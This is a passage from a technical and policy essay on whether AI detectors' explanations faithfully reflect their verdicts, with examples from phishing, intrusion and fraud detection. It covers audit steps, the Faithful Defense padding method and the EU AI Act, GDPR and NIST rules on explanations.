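An unfaithful explanation may lead to the wrong response. An analyst who believes urgent wording got the IT Support email flagged might write a company-wide rule against urgent wording. That rule would block genuine reminders and miss politely worded phishing emails.

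It may also hide a shortcut. In the example above, the more accurate network catches 120 more phishing pages a day than XSEC. Suppose the more accurate network relies on a shortcut, and a new kind of attack makes it miss every page for one day. XSEC, if it still worked, would catch 9,480 pages that day, which would cancel 79 days of the other network's lead. But XSEC could have the same weakness. Its explanations of network attacks showed the suspicious time-to-live feature, and the researchers counted this in its favour. A faithful explanation helps only if someone who knows how the data were collected reads and acts on it.

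When a verdict concerns a person, a false explanation can lead to an accusation that nobody can justify. For example, a bank might freeze an account and tell the customer that the reason was a large transfer at night, when the detector had mainly responded to the customer's postcode. The customer could then prove that the transfer was legitimate without addressing the real reason for the freeze.

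An operator can avoid some of these problems by deploying the accurate detector without showing explanations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the detector will be used.

### How much faithfulness does each use need?

| Use | Faithful explanation of each verdict | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Dispensable | A low false positive rate on current traffic and a quick way to undo a block |
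| Analyst triage | Useful | Evidence about the threat that the analyst can check |
| Forensic or legal evidence | Essential if the verdict itself is part of the evidence | Results that another expert can reproduce |
| Decisions about a person | Essential | A human review and a chance for the person to reply |

When a detector blocks automatically, nobody reads an explanation before it acts, and some explanation methods would be too slow. In Shreekumar and colleagues' experiment, xNIDS, a method designed for intrusion detection, took about two hours to explain the network-intrusion test set, while XSEC took under five seconds. Developers still benefit from faithful explanations when they check a detector for shortcuts before release or investigate a wrongly blocked page. They can produce these for a sample of cases, so the detector needn't explain every verdict.

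In triage, analysts often want evidence about the threat itself, such as a link to earlier incidents. A tool can supply this without any claim about the detector, provided the evidence is labelled as being about the threat. If the tool displays "flagged because", the operator should test whether the stated reason is what caused the flag. The analyst who releases the payslip email after reading "mismatched sender plus link" is relying on those two features being the whole reason it was flagged.

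In forensic work, the need for an explanation depends on what the expert is trying to prove. An expert can often show that a file is malicious by running it in isolation and recording what it does, so the detector's reasons don't matter. If the expert instead presents the detector's verdict as evidence, the other side can fairly ask what produced it, and the answer has to be the same each time. When Shreekumar and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same PDF files, the two lists of top ten features shared only 12% of their entries on average. On phishing websites the overlap was 56%.

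An explanation can also point to real evidence that the model hardly used. In Jia and colleagues' second experiment, which used product photographs, ViT's heatmaps overlapped most with the true defects. Their overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the other networks' usual heatmaps. But ViT's heatmaps did worst in the deletion test. An inspector could use them to find a defect, but shouldn't testify that the network flagged the item because of it.

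Faithfulness matters most when a verdict leads to action against someone, such as closing a customer's account or accusing an employee of leaking files. That person needs to know the real reason for the verdict to contest it. An interpretable model is the safer choice here if its loss of accuracy is tolerable, since more errors can mean more people wrongly accused. If only an opaque detector is accurate enough, the operator can use it to choose cases for investigation and require the investigator to base the decision on evidence that doesn't come from the detector.

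### Can test results be enough?

An operator has a reasonable case for ignoring explanations altogether. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. An operator could similarly test a detector on fresh data, monitor its errors and replace it when it fails. The fraud experiments support this view, since explanations didn't make professional analysts measurably more accurate. Faithfulness scores are also less settled than error rates, so an operator who insisted on a high score could end up with a worse detector, chosen on a result that a different filler would have reversed.

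Jia and colleagues partly accept this argument. They still consider DenseNet and ResNet appropriate where accuracy is the main aim, although those networks' heatmaps did no better than chance. But they want the faithfulness results to accompany the accuracy figures, so that nobody claims too much for the heatmaps.

The argument works well for automatic blocking, where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and usually easy to reverse. It works less well where attackers adapt, because a detector's past results can stop predicting its performance. In Litvak's tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 30% when phishing senders' domains matched their links. An operator would have learned of this weakness in advance from a faithful explanation that cited matching domains as a sign of safety.

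Test results also don't show whether a particular verdict is right. If 99% of a bank's fraud verdicts are right, a customer with a frozen account still doesn't know whether her verdict is among the 1% that are wrong.

### Auditing the candidates

Jia and colleagues propose an audit for industrial inspection that begins with the purpose of the explanation, then checks accuracy, and then tests faithfulness. The same order suits security detectors, so the steps below adapt the audit and add the checks that earlier experiments showed to be necessary.

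1. Write down what the explanation will claim, and choose a deletion or sufficiency test to match.
2. Collect new test data, preferably from the operator's own traffic and from a later period than the training data. Keep related items together. Jia and colleagues put all wafers from one manufacturing lot into the same part of their data, because a network could otherwise learn a lot's peculiarities in training and profit from them in the test. Messages from one phishing campaign need the same treatment.
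3. Set every candidate to the same false positive rate and compare recall.
4. Fix the detector, the explanation method and the perturbation together, record all three, including the filler, and repeat the test if any of them changes.
5. Explain all the candidates with one common method as well as with the method that staff will see.
6. Report several metrics, each with a random baseline and a measure of uncertainty.
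7. Decide before the test which result would rule an explanation out. One that does no better than randomly chosen features shouldn't appear on an analyst's screen.

The third step matters because loosening a detector's threshold can raise its recall but also cause more false alarms. XSEC would need a stricter threshold to match the other network's false positive rate, and its recall, already slightly lower, would probably fall further behind.

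Measuring realistic false positive rates also requires far more data than most studies have. An operator who can tolerate 1,000 false alarms per million harmless pages needs a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a test on 1,000 harmless pages would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to set a threshold. Even zero false alarms on 3,000 harmless pages would only just give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.1%. A test on 100,000 harmless pages would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

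Jia and colleagues recommend RISE, the random-masking method, as the common method. RISE takes 4,000 runs per item, so explaining 31,000 alerts a day would take 124 million extra runs. That makes it better suited to an audit of a few hundred items than to daily use. A common method isn't necessarily a fair one, however. RISE worked well on wafers but badly on product photographs, so the audit should also check it against random deletion.

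Jia and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. For each network, they resampled their 594 deletion results 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the averages. The range was 0.192 to 0.231 for ViT and 0.474 to 0.515 for ResNet. These ranges measure how much the choice of wafers matters, but not how much retraining might change the network, because the 594 results came from only three training runs. The researchers also replaced one of Swin's planned runs after it failed, so an operator should ask suppliers how many runs they discarded.

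An operator should require separate results for flagged and unflagged items, because an average over all items would hide the difference between them. Deletion tests reveal little about why a detector passed an item, so the deletion areas on wafers without a defect were well above each network's average, ranging from 0.593 for ViT to 0.873 for DenseNet.

An operator should not use one metric as a substitute for the others. In Shreekumar and colleagues' phishing test, LEMNA's explanations were more concentrated on a few features than XSEC's (sparsity scores of 0.935 and 0.793, where 1 is best). They were easier to read, but the paper reports that they were generally less faithful.

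If the detector is a commercial language model, the operator may be unable to inspect its internals or control when the supplier updates it. An auditor can still remove from the input whatever the model's self-explanation cites, then run the model again. The operator should ask for a fixed model version and repeat the audit when that version changes.

### What do faithful explanations give away?

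A faithful explanation gives its reader accurate information about the detector, and that reader may be an attacker. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) argue that this risk is greater for interpretable models. Explaining an opaque model with LIME or SHAP may reveal a few important features, but a rule from an interpretable model reveals the verdict for every item that satisfies it. They fear that companies will keep using opaque models to protect their secrets.

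Their method, Faithful Defense, works for models made of if-then rules. It gives the reader the real rule with extra conditions attached, chosen so that the explanation applies to as few items as possible:

$$\min_{e}\ \operatorname{supp}(e) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad r \subseteq e, \quad |e| \le l$$

Here $r$ is the set of conditions in the rule that the item triggered, $e$ is the set of conditions in the explanation, $\operatorname{supp}(e)$ is the number of training items that meet every condition in $e$, and $l$ is the maximum length. Every added condition must be true of the item.

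The email detector amounts to one rule, which flags any email with a mismatched sender and a link. Suppose 1,000 training emails fit that rule, 300 of them also have urgent wording, and 40 of those arrived on a Sunday. If the IT Support email arrived on a Sunday, the explanation could be "mismatched sender, link, urgent wording, sent on a Sunday". This explanation is true, because every email that fits it is flagged, but it covers only 40 of the 1,000 training emails. If a later email fits an explanation the system has already given, the system repeats it, which adds no new information.

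Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and report that it protected the model effectively. They aim to slow copying, since anyone who can submit enough items will eventually learn a good deal from the verdicts alone. Their examples concern loans and insurance, but a detector's operator worries more about attackers evading detection than about rivals copying the model. Limiting what each explanation reveals should help against both, but they tested it only against copying.

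The method also uses a narrow definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation only has to contain the whole rule, whatever else it contains. An analyst who read the padded explanation could easily conclude that a calmly worded email would have got through, the same mistake the original unfaithful explanation caused. So operators should give their own analysts the plain rule and keep the padded explanation for outsiders. The sender of a blocked email usually needs no explanation.

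Mia and Pritom found in *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025) that explanation methods can be manipulated. An analyst who trusts an explanation too readily may therefore dismiss a real threat.

### What do the rules require?

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. Under one of them, explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced its output. NIST distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. The principles are voluntary and set no test or minimum score.

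The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Article 15 requires suppliers to state how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. The Act does not require suppliers to measure whether their systems' explanations are faithful.

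None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The standards could still introduce tests of explanations.

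Most of the detectors discussed here would fall outside these duties anyway. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. It also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and important digital networks, but the Act's introductory recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. An ordinary phishing filter isn't on the list. A detector might fall under Annex III, though, if its operator uses it to monitor workers' behaviour, decide whether to withdraw public benefits, or help police judge the reliability of evidence.

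Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system have a right to an explanation. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The article includes no measure of faithfulness, and a clear explanation could still be false.

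It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so one could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

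A commentary published by AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where people have no equivalent right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and the AI Act's exception for fraud detection doesn't remove that protection. A detector that automatically freezes someone's bank account could well be covered, while one that alerts an analyst who actually makes the decision probably wouldn't be.

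The EU Court of Justice explained what this right involves in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested it might be enough to tell her how much changes to her data would have altered the result, which is close to what a perturbation test measures. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

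The phrase "actually applied" comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations, because a convincing explanation that misdescribed the procedure wouldn't satisfy it. Zhong and colleagues go further, reading European law and US credit law as requiring completely faithful explanations. But the ruling, the AI Act and NIST's principles don't set out how to measure faithfulness or how much is enough. An operator who wants measured faithfulness has to require it in the purchase contract and specify the explanation method, the test and the margin over a random baseline that the supplier must achieve.
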